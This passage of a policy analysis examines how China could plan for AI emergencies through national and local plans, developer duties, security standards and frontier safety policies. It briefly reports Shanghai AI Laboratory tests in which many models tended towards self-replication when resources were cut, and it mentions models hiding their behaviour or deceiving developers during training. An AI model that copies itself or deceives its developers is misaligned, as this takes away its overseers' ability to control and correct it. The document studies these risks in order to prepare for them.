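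Scholars have also drafted whole AI laws. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is a translation organised by Concordia AI of an unofficial draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang and colleagues write that version 1.1 would require AI providers to assess risks before and during deployment and to manage them through systems set up in advance. That would give companies a legal duty to prepare, which a government plan could build on.

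However, a law may take a long time. *The AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility* (人工智能法：必要性与可行性), a 2024 symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, said that faster AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view, but that the legislation's aims, structure and specific rules were still very controversial. In late 2025, Zhou acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagreed about whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law at all.

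Most other proposals call for preparedness in general. In September 2024, scientists from several countries met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) recommended that states develop authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents, and that these authorities jointly draw up a global contingency plan. It also proposed an international body to ensure that states adopt minimum measures, such as registering models and setting "tripwires", or warning thresholds. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a summary of the meeting, attributes the urgency to the participants' view that highly capable AI could arrive at any time.

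The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. Their support suggests that the idea has reached people who advise the government. But the statement is addressed to all states, and any of the four options would be consistent with it as long as China had an authority that could act.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, proposed that countries agree on response protocols that would start when an AI system crossed a risk threshold. These could include more human oversight until developers had shown the system to be safe. Concordia AI reported that in November 2025 an expert group at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. However, the conference's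 official summaries barely mentioned AI, so senior leaders may not have paid the proposal much attention.

Zhang and colleagues focus on developers, who they want to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They suggest making this a condition of registering a model with the government. Comparing this to fire safety, they write that they are more interested in "fire-resistant building codes" than in fire escapes. In the hospital case, their approach might have stopped the company from releasing an agent that could delete live records. But if an agent deleted records anyway, someone would still have to run the response, and the paper does not propose which level of plan should specify who.

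### Which option do the rules favour?

The rules favour a national special plan, with the CAC as the lead department. This is an inference from the texts, as no Chinese authority appears to have said so publicly. It rests mainly on the range of sectors an AI failure could affect and on the Overall Plan, which leaves it to special plans to set departments' duties under a national command body. The definition in Article 9 also supports a special plan but would not rule out a joint departmental one.

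The inference would be weaker if most AI emergencies turned out to be data losses or system failures. The cybersecurity plan already covers those, so adding a good AI chapter to it might be enough.

The CAC may also prefer to start with a departmental plan, because it could issue one without waiting for the State Council. If so, it would be sensible for the CAC to have the health commission and MIIT sign the plan, and to state in it who can order a company to switch off an agent that hospitals are using.

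## What would provinces and cities have to add?

Once a national AI plan existed, provinces, cities and counties would have to write or revise their own plans to carry it out.

Shaanxi's *Measures for the Management of Emergency Plans* (陕西省突发事件应急预案管理办法, 2024) keep the national division of work. The provincial plan covers response actions and the duties of cities, while city and county plans cover warnings, reports and on-site measures. For AI, a provincial plan might require every city to keep a list of the hospitals, banks and utilities that depend on AI agents. The city plan would name the official who calls the developer and set out how those organisations switch to manual work.

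Yuncheng, a city in neighbouring Shanxi province, separates county work from city work in its own implementing measures (运城市突发事件应急预案管理实施办法, 2025). County plans there include patrols, last-minute warnings and "calling and waking" (叫应叫醒) the people at risk. These measures suit a village facing a flash flood at night, but most would be useless in an AI incident. A county could help more by finding out which local organisations use the faulty system and checking that they have switched it off.

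Lower levels of government often wait for the level above to finish its plans. In 2024, the emergency committee office of Pudong, a Shanghai district, reported that the district had revised 25 special plans but had not finished another 12, partly because the related city plans were late (notice on 2024 emergency plans, 关于做好2024年应急预案体系建设工作的通知). But a city can start before the national text is final. When Shanghai's environment bureau drafted a new plan for environmental emergencies, it took account of a national plan that was still out for consultation (drafting note, 《上海市突发生态环境事件应急预案》编制说明). Cities could do the same once a draft national AI plan was in circulation.

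### How local rules differ

Under Article 7 of Gansu's implementing measures (甘肃省突发事件应急预案管理实施办法, 2025), a body that wants to add or drop a special plan must first get approval from the government at its own level. The government can also order a body to write a special plan that isn't on the work programme. Gansu's cyberspace office therefore could not create an AI special plan, or later drop it, without the provincial government's approval, but the provincial government could assign it one at any time.

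Yuncheng also applies the approval rule to departmental plans. This makes them somewhat slower to adopt, although a department that saw the need early could presumably put the plan on its own sector's programme. Shanghai is less formal. In March 2026, its emergency management bureau told lead departments to consult it if they needed to add to their revision schedules.

Yuncheng also sets some of the drafting deadlines that the 2024 Measures lack. If a draft affects an organisation's duties, the organisation must reply in writing within 15 working days, even if it has no comments. Once the emergency management department has cleared a special plan, the drafters have 10 working days to send it to the city government. These deadlines would make it harder for a department to delay an AI plan by not answering, but they wouldn't force two departments to agree.

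The table compares the rules that matter most for AI. The Shanghai column combines the city's 2024 consultation draft (上海市突发事件应急预案管理实施办法（征求意见稿）) with the rules in force in Minhang district (闵行区突发事件应急预案管理实施办法, 2025). Minhang based its text on the city's final version.

| | Gansu | Shaanxi | Yuncheng | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise of special and departmental plans | Every three years | Every three years | Every three years | Every two years |
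| Review of government plans | Every three years | Every three years, and after each emergency response | Every three years | Every two years |
| Special plan outside the programme | Needs approval | No specific rule | Needs approval | No specific rule |
| Filing by private companies | Left to national rules | No general route | Required | Required for listed organisations in the city draft; Minhang refers to other rules |

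Shanghai's two-year intervals are stricter than the national minimum for exercises and reviews. For AI, the two-year review is a clear improvement on the city's earlier rules, which made each plan valid for five years. According to the official explanation of the draft, the review replaces that limit and must conclude that the plan remains valid, needs revision or should be scrapped.

In Gansu and Yuncheng, by contrast, the approving body can let the drafters postpone a revision if a review finds that little has changed. The delay can generally be up to two years in Gansu and cannot exceed two years in Yuncheng. An AI plan could therefore go about five years without a revision, unless officials recognised a major change in the risk.

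Some local rules also set exercise intervals for organisations that must practise under the 2024 Measures but have no fixed interval there. In Shaanxi, mines, builders, handlers of dangerous goods, public transport operators, hospitals and schools must hold an exercise at least every six months. Gansu's rules also cover operators of important infrastructure and utilities, but the duty there is to rehearse plans for work-safety accidents. If officials counted a data centre as important infrastructure, its operator could comply by practising for a fire without ever rehearsing for a model failure. Gansu also requires industrial parks and development zones to hold a general exercise every year.

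Of the four, only Yuncheng covers what happens to the results of an exercise. The organiser must send its summary, evaluation and records to the emergency management department and the sector regulator within 30 working days after the exercise. These reports would be valuable to an AI regulator because they would show the same weakness turning up in different places.

### Which companies have to file their plans

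The 2024 Measures have no filing route for private companies' plans, and Gansu defers to national rules. Shaanxi has a route for centrally and provincially owned companies. Yuncheng goes furthest, because its Article 34 covers "other enterprises" (其他企业) as well as state-owned companies and large groups. These other enterprises must file their overall plans with the local emergency management department and their special plans with the sector regulator. A private AI company there would have to file any plan it had, though the article doesn't require it to write one.

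The Shanghai draft would have done both. It listed organisations that must have a plan and required them to file it with their sector regulator and the emergency management department. The list included "large and medium-sized enterprises" (大中型企业), which on its face covers the city's main AI developers. But the phrase appears between hotels and supermarkets in an item about public places, so officials could read it as covering only premises the public visits. Minhang's rules contain no such list, but that doesn't show whether the city kept the list in its final version. The draft is therefore weak evidence that Shanghai's AI companies must file plans today.

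Filing would be of limited use if nobody at the receiving office could judge an AI plan. Shaanxi and Yuncheng address this problem for their own plans by requiring a panel of experts to examine the draft. Shaanxi's panel normally has at least five members, who must include specialists in emergency management and emergency plans, and the drafters should also invite specialists from the sector. Yuncheng's panel has at least three members, one of them from the sector. A small inland city may struggle to find someone who understands AI agents, but Shaanxi allows panel members to take part online.

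### What local plans already say about AI

The local plans and rules that mention AI mostly treat it as a tool for emergency management. In Beijing, Mentougou district's draft *Overall Emergency Plan* (北京市门头沟区突发事件总体应急预案（2026年修订）, 2026) calls for "deep application" (深度应用) of AI and other new technologies in monitoring, command and the allocation of resources. In Shanghai, Minhang district's draft overall plan (闵行区突发事件总体应急预案（征求意见稿）, 2026) refers to the "enabling role" (赋能作用) of big data and AI. Draft measures for managing emergency plans in two other Beijing districts, Yanqing (北京市延庆区突发事件应急预案管理办法（2025年修订）（征求意见稿）, 2025) and Chaoyang (北京市朝阳区突发事件应急预案管理办法（征求意见稿）), encourage officials to use AI in that work.

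Both districts' draft overall plans came after the 2025 Overall Plan, and both have a section on monitoring. Neither repeats the national list of things to monitor, which includes "AI security". The drafters may have wanted a shorter text, since they left out the other items too. But an official who read only the district's plan would not learn that AI was something to monitor.

The two districts differ on who would respond. Mentougou makes its cyberspace office responsible for coordinating cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, just as the national plan makes the CAC responsible. If a type of event has no standing command body, the district leader in charge of that field sets up a temporary one. An AI incident would therefore have either an obvious coordinator or a procedure for choosing one.

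Minhang's draft has a long table of lead departments for different types of emergency, from snow and ice to fishing boats, but it has no entry for AI or cybersecurity. The district's cyberspace office appears only in the passage on public opinion. However, the draft provides for six special command bodies and names only four, so one of the other two may handle cyber incidents.

These are district documents, so they don't show what the city-level plans of Beijing and Shanghai contain, let alone those of Hangzhou and Shenzhen. The Shanghai government's priorities are clearer from its 2026–2030 plan for a resilient and safe city (上海市韧性安全城市建设“十五五”规划, 2026). It orders emergency plans for "emerging fields such as low-altitude aviation" (低空通航等新兴领域), which includes drones. AI could count as another emerging field, but the ones the plan names in its passages on safety supervision and legislation are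 hydrogen, solar power, factories in high-rise buildings and new kinds of tourism.

The same document includes eight AI projects for public safety, among them fire warnings, weather forecasts, police models and the tracing of epidemics. It also includes AI agents to monitor crowds, traffic and utilities. Shanghai intends to prepare for the loss of roads, power and networks, but the plan has no measure for an AI system that keeps running and gives emergency staff wrong information. As the city comes to depend on these systems, an AI emergency could also do harm in its own command centre.

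### Could a city act before the central government?

National and local rules do not require a national special plan to exist before a city writes its own. Local governments make their own plans and base their programmes on local risks, and Gansu requires approval only from the same level of government, not the one above. Shanghai's instruction on low-altitude aviation suggests a city can decide for itself that a new technology needs a plan.

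A city AI plan could assign tasks to the city's own departments, districts and public hospitals. It could also name the official who orders a local developer to suspend a service under Article 73 of the Emergency Response Law. If the developer controls the service centrally, that order might stop the harm across the country. This is the best argument for the few cities where the main developers are based to have a plan, even if no other city does.

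The same order could leave hospitals in other provinces without a system they rely on. A city plan could not require those provinces to prepare their hospitals for this, and it could not direct central bodies.

A city could not set the official grades for AI emergencies, because Article 3 of the Emergency Response Law reserves grading standards for the State Council or a department it designates. The city could still define its own response levels. Yuncheng and Yanqing leave these levels to the plan's drafters, as long as the drafters respect higher-level plans. A city might, for example, start its highest response when ten hospitals lose an AI system, without grading the event "especially serious".

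What a city's plan must cover also depends on the city's rank. Beijing and Shanghai have the status of provinces, so they would normally direct the response even to an especially serious event on their territory. Hangzhou and Shenzhen answer to provincial governments, so Zhejiang or Guangdong would normally take over once an event became serious. A Hangzhou plan would therefore be most useful in the first hours, and would need to explain how the city hands over command to the province.

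The city would also have to decide what sort of emergency it was planning for. Under Yanqing's draft, the district government approves special plans for accidents, while a Party leadership body or command body approves those for public-security events. If a city with similar rules treated AI failures as accidents and AI-enabled terrorism as a public-security matter, it might need two approvals or two plans.

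If the central government later issued its own AI plan, the city would have to revise its plan to match. That extra work is a drawback, and Pudong's unfinished plans suggest that many officials would rather wait. But the city could probably keep the parts most specific to it, such as its contacts at the developers and its list of hospitals that depend on AI.

### Joint plans between regions

Article 13 of the 2024 Measures partly addresses incidents that cross provincial borders. It lets neighbouring or related local governments, or their departments, write a joint plan for regional emergencies. The plan sets out how they share information, connect their chains of command, coordinate their measures and supply resources. The word "related" (相关) is useful for AI because the developer and the injured patients may be in provinces that are far apart.

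It is less clear whether scattered failures of one online service count as a "regional" emergency. The article was evidently written with rivers and adjoining territory in mind. Minhang's broader rules also allow joint plans to protect important facilities or provide emergency support. Two governments with rules like these could agree to lend each other engineers and backup systems without first deciding what kind of emergency an AI failure is.

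The governments involved, or departments they authorise, decide how to approve a joint plan. Provincial cyberspace offices could therefore sign one with their governments' permission, without waiting for the State Council. In the case of the deleted hospital records, a joint plan could require Zhejiang to warn Anhui and Jiangxi before it suspended the agent, and give their hospitals a fixed time to print medication lists or call in extra staff. It could also require all three provinces to send injury reports to one office, where staff would see sooner that the cases had the same cause.

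In its 2026–2030 plan, Shanghai promises better joint plans for the Yangtze River Delta, closer links between the region's special plans and a shared platform for emergency information. The region already has a mechanism for coordinating emergency responses, so AI could be added to existing work. But the delta grouping includes only Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui, so the hospitals in Jiangxi would not benefit from a delta plan unless the members invited the province to join.

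A joint plan also depends on consent, because it binds only the governments that sign it and none of them can overrule another on whether to switch the agent off. Three provinces could probably make such a plan work, but a popular AI service may have users in every province, and a separate agreement for every combination of provinces would be unworkable.

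## What must AI developers prepare?

Someone at the developer has to know how to stop the system and restore what it damaged, however well governments coordinate their plans. Chinese law requires almost every AI developer to have a plan for cybersecurity incidents, but it requires little preparation specific to AI. The documents that deal with failures of AI models are a recommended standard, a practice guide and some voluntary promises. Companies that want to register a public AI service still have good reason to follow the standard.

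### Duties in law

The Cybersecurity Law (网络安全法) requires every network operator to draw up an emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents. If one occurs, the operator must activate the plan at once, take remedial measures and report to the authorities. This duty was in Article 25 of the original law, which now has a higher number because the October 2025 revision inserted a new Article 20 on AI ahead of it.

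A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so any company with an online AI product must have an emergency plan. If an operator has no plan, the authorities can order it to write one and fine it if it refuses. The CAC's separate reporting rules cover both foreign and domestic operators, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

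The new Article 20 does not change what a developer's plan must contain. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China notes that the article is in a chapter on general state support for cybersecurity and creates no binding obligations for developers.

The Personal Information Protection Law also requires companies that handle personal information to have an emergency plan for incidents involving it. In industry and telecoms, MIIT's data security plan gives the main responsibility to the company that processes the data, on the principle that whoever manages a business also manages its data and keeps it secure.

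These duties leave much the same gap as the government's cybersecurity and data plans, because a chatbot company could comply by preparing only for hackers, outages and leaks.

The main rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), do not require an emergency plan. The CAC and six other central bodies issued them in July 2023. Under these rules, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public must also pass a security assessment and register.

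Under Article 2, the measures also do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The hypothetical Hangzhou company whose agent deleted patient records sells only to hospitals, so it could argue that it is exempt. A developer testing a powerful model internally would have an even stronger case for exemption. Both would still need a cybersecurity plan.

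### What goes into a company's plan

Article 16 of the 2024 Measures lists what a unit plan should cover. The drafters evidently had factories and crowded buildings in mind, but the Hangzhou company could apply most of the list to its agent:

- **People responsible.** The plan would name an engineer on call and a manager who can suspend the agent in the middle of the night.
- **Monitoring.** Staff would watch for signs such as an unusual number of deletions.
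- **Reporting.** The plan would list the cyberspace office, the police and MIIT's local regulator, with the deadline for each.
- **Response measures.** Engineers would withdraw the agent's permissions, return to the previous version and restore the records.
- **Evacuation.** Nobody has to leave a building, but hospitals may have to move to paper records or a backup system, and the company would have to tell them quickly.
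- **Resources.** The company would need clean backups that the agent cannot reach, spare computing capacity and people who know the hospitals' systems.

The list does not specifically require a company to decide beforehand when it would switch off a product that other organisations depend on. For the Hangzhou company, this is probably the most important decision in the plan.

The 2024 Measures don't explain how to judge whether a software hazard is minor, so a start-up with one chatbot may not be able to tell whether it qualifies for the shorter format.

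Under Article 26, a centrally owned group files its overall plan with the MEM and its special plans with the national lead department for the type of event each plan covers. Its subsidiaries file their overall plans with the local emergency management department and their special plans with the local sector regulator. The bodies that supervise the company receive copies.

China Mobile, a centrally owned telecoms group that also develops AI models, would have to follow these rules. But it would be unclear where the company should file a special plan for AI failures, because AI has no lead department yet.

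Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek are private companies, so they would have to file their emergency plans only if sector rules or local rules like Yuncheng's required it. No national office can therefore count on receiving plans from the companies with China's most capable models. The CAC could change this fairly easily for services offered to the public by asking for the plan when a company registers a model.

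### The national standard for generative AI

The most detailed requirements are in GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law simply by ignoring it. But according to its introduction, it supports the registration and assessment of AI services, and Zhang and colleagues treat compliance as a condition for offering a model to the public.

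Section 5.3, the main emergency provision, requires providers to continuously monitor user input to guard against attacks, and to test the model routinely. Providers must also have "model emergency management measures" (模型应急管理措施), promptly deal with any security problem they find, and retrain the model to correct it. Section 5.4 requires another security assessment after an important update.

Zhang and colleagues write that the standard directs developers to establish "plans for managing security emergencies". The Chinese text is slightly weaker because it uses the word for measures (措施), not the standard term for an emergency plan (应急预案). A company could probably comply by including a few pages in its operating manual.

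Under section 6.6, providers need backups and a recovery strategy for their data, models, software frameworks and tools, with an emphasis on keeping the business running. Under section 6.7, providers of models that run on a user's own device must be able to send it security patches. When a major update comes out, they must also repeatedly remind users who have not updated for a long time. These measures would help with a faulty model on a phone, but not with copies of an openly released model that other people run on their own servers.

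An annex explains how assessors can check each requirement. For the emergency measures, they look for a description in the company's documents and for records of monitoring and of the problems the company has dealt with. If anything is missing, the company fails that item. For backups, they also check the backup files and logs, and confirm that either nothing has gone wrong or the company recovered promptly.

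The check on backups is better because it tests whether recovery has worked in practice. For the emergency measures, the annex does not instruct assessors to ask for a demonstration of a shutdown or a return to an earlier version. It does have them interview the person responsible for intellectual property and the staff who monitor the service, so adding an interview with the person who can suspend the model would not be a big change.

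The annex also recommends much more frequent updates than the 2024 Measures do. Providers should update their list of at least 10,000 banned or sensitive keywords every week and their bank of at least 2,000 test questions every month. Chinese regulators could therefore reasonably expect AI companies to review an emergency plan more often than every three years.

Most of the standard's 31 risks concern content, such as subversion, discrimination, intellectual property violations and privacy breaches. The last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive uses, including medical information, finance and automatic control. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot would therefore count as a security problem under the standard, even though it falls outside the cybersecurity plans. The company would have to fix it promptly, but the standard does not require the company to tell the authorities.

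The 31 risks do not include a model escaping its operators' control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that an early draft, from February 2024, did mention self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons, and told providers to pay attention to long-term risks. The final versions of China's first AI security standards concentrated on current harms, according to an issue of AI Safety in China.

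Compliance may also be uneven. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. The translation's introduction questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The emergency provisions are not among the strictest, but a company in a hurry could still write an emergency plan and never test it.

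### TC260's emergency response guide

In September 2025, TC260 published the only national document devoted to emergency response for AI services. It is one of the practice guides that the committee's secretariat produces to explain standards and advise on applying them, so it ranks below a national standard.

The guide applies to generative AI providers and to the departments that respond to incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. TC260 consulted the public on a draft for less than two weeks in December 2024.

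English-language summaries disagree about how many types of incident the guide covers. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten categories, as do Zhang and colleagues. AI Safety in China lists three: harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) helps explain the difference, as it names the same three "among others" and traces the classification to GB/T 20986-2023, a general standard for cybersecurity incidents.

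That standard has ten categories:

1. malicious programs
2. network attacks
3. data security incidents
4. information content incidents
5. failures of equipment and facilities
6. violations of operating rules, including mistakes
7. security weaknesses, such as vulnerabilities
8. abnormal behaviour
9. force majeure
10. other incidents

The three types in the shorter lists are probably the most relevant to generative AI. In the general standard, "abnormal behaviour" refers to unusual access or traffic on a network, although it sounds like a category for a misbehaving model.

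AI Safety in China gives examples of each of the three main types of incident. Content incidents include an AI service explaining hacking or data theft techniques. Data incidents include leaks, tampering, and poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Cyberattacks include tampering with the model and flooding the service with requests until it stops working.

The guide uses three criteria to judge severity: the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss, and the harm to society. There are four levels, as in the government's plans. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of Level 1, the most serious, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of Level 2. Level 3 is for significant incidents and Level 4 for ordinary ones.

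These criteria are more flexible than the thresholds in MIIT's data plan. A company could give a high grade to an incident at a hospital because the service is important, even if few people's data are involved. But two companies could grade similar incidents differently, and each would have a commercial reason to choose the lower grade.

The table combines the tasks listed by Digital Policy Alert and AI Safety in China.

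| Phase | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Write a response strategy, a management plan and measures for each category and level; set up an incident response team and escalation procedures; train staff and hold drills; build a knowledge base of risks; maintain keyword lists and test questions; protect data and systems; arrange outside help |
| Monitoring and warning | Write a monitoring strategy; watch inputs, outputs, model parameters and system traffic in real time; analyse the data; set up automatic alerts |
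| Handling | Assess and classify the incident; activate the plan; investigate; contain the harm, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model; report; recover and test the service |
| Review and improvement | Audit the response; evaluate preparations regularly; run simulations; share what staff have learned; update the strategy and manuals |

Companies should report incidents at Level 3 or above immediately and can report less serious ones through routine channels. For the preparation phase, the guide also relies on section 5.2 of GB/T 20985.1-2017, an older standard on managing information security incidents. A company with a competent cybersecurity team would therefore find much of the work familiar.

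If the Hangzhou company followed the guide, it would probably classify the deleted records as a data security incident and grade it at Level 1 or 2. Its response team could contain the damage by suspending the agent, but the company would need to add a list of the customers who depend most on the agent and a way to warn them before suspending it.

AI Safety in China found that the guide closely follows China's procedures for cybersecurity incidents. The guide briefly refers to cyberattacks but does not mention other dangerous misuse or loss of control. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released the same month, covers both misuse and loss of control. TC260 therefore recognised these dangers but did not give companies specific emergency procedures for them.

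The newsletter still described the guide as a useful foundation, because response teams and reporting channels could later handle more serious risks. This seems right for reporting and shutdowns, but it is less convincing for a model that hides its behaviour, since monitoring may show nothing unusual until the harm has begun.

### What TC260 added in 2026

In January 2026, TC260 circulated a draft guide on the secure use of AI applications (人工智能应用安全指引 总则). The organisations that drafted it included the MEM's big data centre, the National Health Commission's statistics centre, two large state-owned banks and AI companies. Emergency officials and hospital administrators therefore already work with AI developers on technical guidance, and the drafters of an AI emergency plan could invite the same organisations to take part.

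The committee released the Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It has separate guidelines for model developers, application builders, operators and users. Its preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and says people should watch whether AI will outpace their ability to predict and control it.

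This is a stronger warning than anything in the emergency response guide. However, TC260's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) has no heading about emergency response, and it is still guidance. A developer could use the framework to decide which failures to prepare for, and the 2025 guide to organise the response.

### What companies have promised

Some Chinese developers have promised more than the law requires. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined 17 other companies in promising to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that point. Each company was to publish a framework explaining how it would do this. Zhang and colleagues write that none of the three Chinese companies had published one, and neither had several of the others.

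In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed domestic AI Safety Commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, test them throughout their life and deal promptly with vulnerabilities and other risks. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five companies signed for the first time. Zhang and colleagues think the new wording may refer to catastrophic misuse, but it is too vague to show what a company would test or when it would stop.

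Companies disclose little about whether they keep these promises. A Concordia AI survey, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. Regulators may know more than the public, but a hospital choosing an AI supplier would have trouble finding out whether the company had prepared for an emergency.

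After the OpenClaw warnings of early 2026, the AI Industry Alliance advised organisations to monitor abnormal behaviour in real time and set up an emergency response mechanism, so that they could shut down an agent, trace what it had done and correct the fault. This is close to what an emergency plan for agents would need, although it was advice rather than a commitment by developers.

Some developers have also started to change how they work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in autumn 2026 on the staged release of the GLM-5.3 model and on ByteDance's new safety department. A staged release helps in an emergency because fewer people depend on the model when its first serious faults appear.

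### Yellow lines and red lines

In January 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under MIIT, wrote that AI was harder to evaluate than traditional software and that older management methods did not fit it well. The academy argued that the industry urgently needed a systematic framework for action. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had already proposed a framework for the most dangerous capabilities in July 2025.

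Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and is intended as a model for other developers. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, among other risks, and uses two thresholds:

- A **yellow line** is an early warning. A developer whose model approaches it should add protection and oversight before continuing.
- A **red line** marks an unacceptable risk. Crossing it can lead to limits on further development or on public release.

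Developers should start looking for these dangers before they train a model. They can estimate its abilities from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training. They then test the model before release and monitor it afterwards.

A model crosses one of the framework's red lines for biology if it lowers the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents. To assess how close a model is to that line, the framework recommends tests such as WMDP-Bio, which measures hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which measures skill in biological research. A high score is a warning sign, but doesn't prove that an amateur could use the model to make a pathogen. Studies that compare people working with and without the model would be better evidence, though they take longer.

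Loss of control is harder to test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to measure self-replication by putting AI agents in two situations where copying themselves might seem useful: a sudden rise in demand on the system and a cut in the agent's resources. The researchers recorded whether each agent recognised a need to act, formed an intention to replicate, made a working copy and checked that the copy had achieved its purpose. According to AI Safety in China, more than half of the 21 models tested tended towards uncontrolled self-replication.

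The researchers designed these situations to bring out the behaviour, so the result does not mean that half of all models would copy themselves in ordinary use. A developer could still watch for the behaviour, setting its yellow line at an intention to replicate and its red line at a working copy. It could also write down who must be told when each line is crossed.

These thresholds may soon matter in practice. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. In May, it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating.

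### Should safety policies become compulsory?

Zhang and colleagues propose making such thresholds a legal requirement. Each developer of the most advanced models would need a frontier safety policy that includes the thresholds, the safeguards for each one, a commitment to test for them and a contingency plan for emergencies.

A company might, for example, set a threshold for substantial help with making a pathogen. If tests showed that a model was getting close, the company could filter questions and answers more strictly or limit who had access. If the model reached the threshold and the safeguards were not good enough, the company would not release it. Agreeing on these steps in advance would spare staff from having to devise a response after an alarming result or argue about it shortly before the launch.

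The proposal would extend the existing registration system. Providers of public AI services already have to produce documents on training data and monitoring, and show that their models pass tests for the 31 risks. The proposal would also require a frontier safety policy and tests for catastrophic risks. At a minimum, the policy would cover several dangerous capabilities that the current model does not yet have. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, or set fixed thresholds and require specific safeguards at each. Zhang and colleagues suggest the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests as a possible starting point, and say that a future AI law could impose the same duties.

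Developers face similar requirements abroad. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027. In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act.

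The experience of Anthropic, an American company, supports the argument for making the policies compulsory. It published the first such policy in 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A company that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors that don't. A legal requirement would apply to all its domestic competitors, but not to companies abroad.

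Zhang and colleagues concede that frontier safety policies have several limits. The policies work mainly for dangers that developers can foresee and measure, so they may miss the most novel ones. They also depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their commitments. Government-led systems may become rigid, and companies that check themselves may hide or underreport problems. The policies mostly cover prevention and monitoring, the first two of the four phases of Chinese emergency response.

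The paper has shorter suggestions for the other two phases. Companies could suspend access to a dangerous model, and cloud providers could cut off the computing power that a runaway model needs to spread. Afterwards, companies could investigate without blaming individuals, so that the people closest to the failure would speak openly. Blame-free investigations may be hard to combine with a system that holds officials and companies accountable for mishandled emergencies.

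The proposal also depends heavily on registration, which limits its reach. Registration applies to certain services for the public in mainland China, so a model that a company uses only internally, or sells only to hospitals, might never be registered. Registration also comes just before release, so a model that deceived its developers during training could cause trouble before anyone had to submit a policy. A separate law could cover these cases but would take longer.

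Openly released models are another difficulty because a company's safety policy can prevent the open release of a dangerous model but has no effect on copies that other people already have. Chinese legal and industry experts, including people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* that Chinese rules largely exempt research and the open release of models. According to AI Safety in China, they also recommended more caution with frontier models because of the extreme risks of misuse.

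The main arguments for compulsory policies are that they fit Chinese procedures and have been adopted elsewhere, not that they have been shown to prevent emergencies. Evidence of prevention would be hard to collect because serious AI emergencies are so rare. But the policies would help with the largest gap in China's current plans, which is what to do about a dangerous model that has not yet harmed anyone. If companies had to report that a model had crossed a threshold, officials could use the report as grounds for a warning.

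### What a national AI plan would probably add

The right-hand column of this table is an inference from the proposals above and the gaps in the current rules. Any new duty for companies would still need to be based on a law, regulation or rule.

| Part of the company's plan | What it needs now | What a national AI plan would probably add |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | By law, cybersecurity and personal information incidents; under TC260's guide, also harmful content | Harm from a model that is running normally, dangerous actions by agents, help with weapons and loss of control |
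| People in charge | Named people under the 2024 Measures; a response team under TC260's guide | A contact whom the lead department can reach at any hour, with the authority to suspend the service |
| Monitoring | Under GB/T 45654-2025, checks for attacks and routine tests | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with reports to officials before any harm occurs |
| Severity | The CAC's and MIIT's criteria for cyber and data incidents; three broad criteria in TC260's guide | One set of criteria for companies and officials, including injuries and the loss of essential services |
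| Reporting | Binding deadlines for cyber and data incidents | A single route for all serious AI incidents |
| Stopping the harm | By law, action against illegal content; under TC260's guide, suspension or retraining | Who can order a shutdown, and how to warn hospitals and other dependent users first |
| Recovery | Under GB/T 45654-2025, backups and a recovery strategy | A tested way back to an earlier version, and help for customers working by hand |
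| Copies outside the company's control | Under GB/T 45654-2025, patches for models on users' devices | Contacts at cloud companies and model-sharing sites that can limit the spread |
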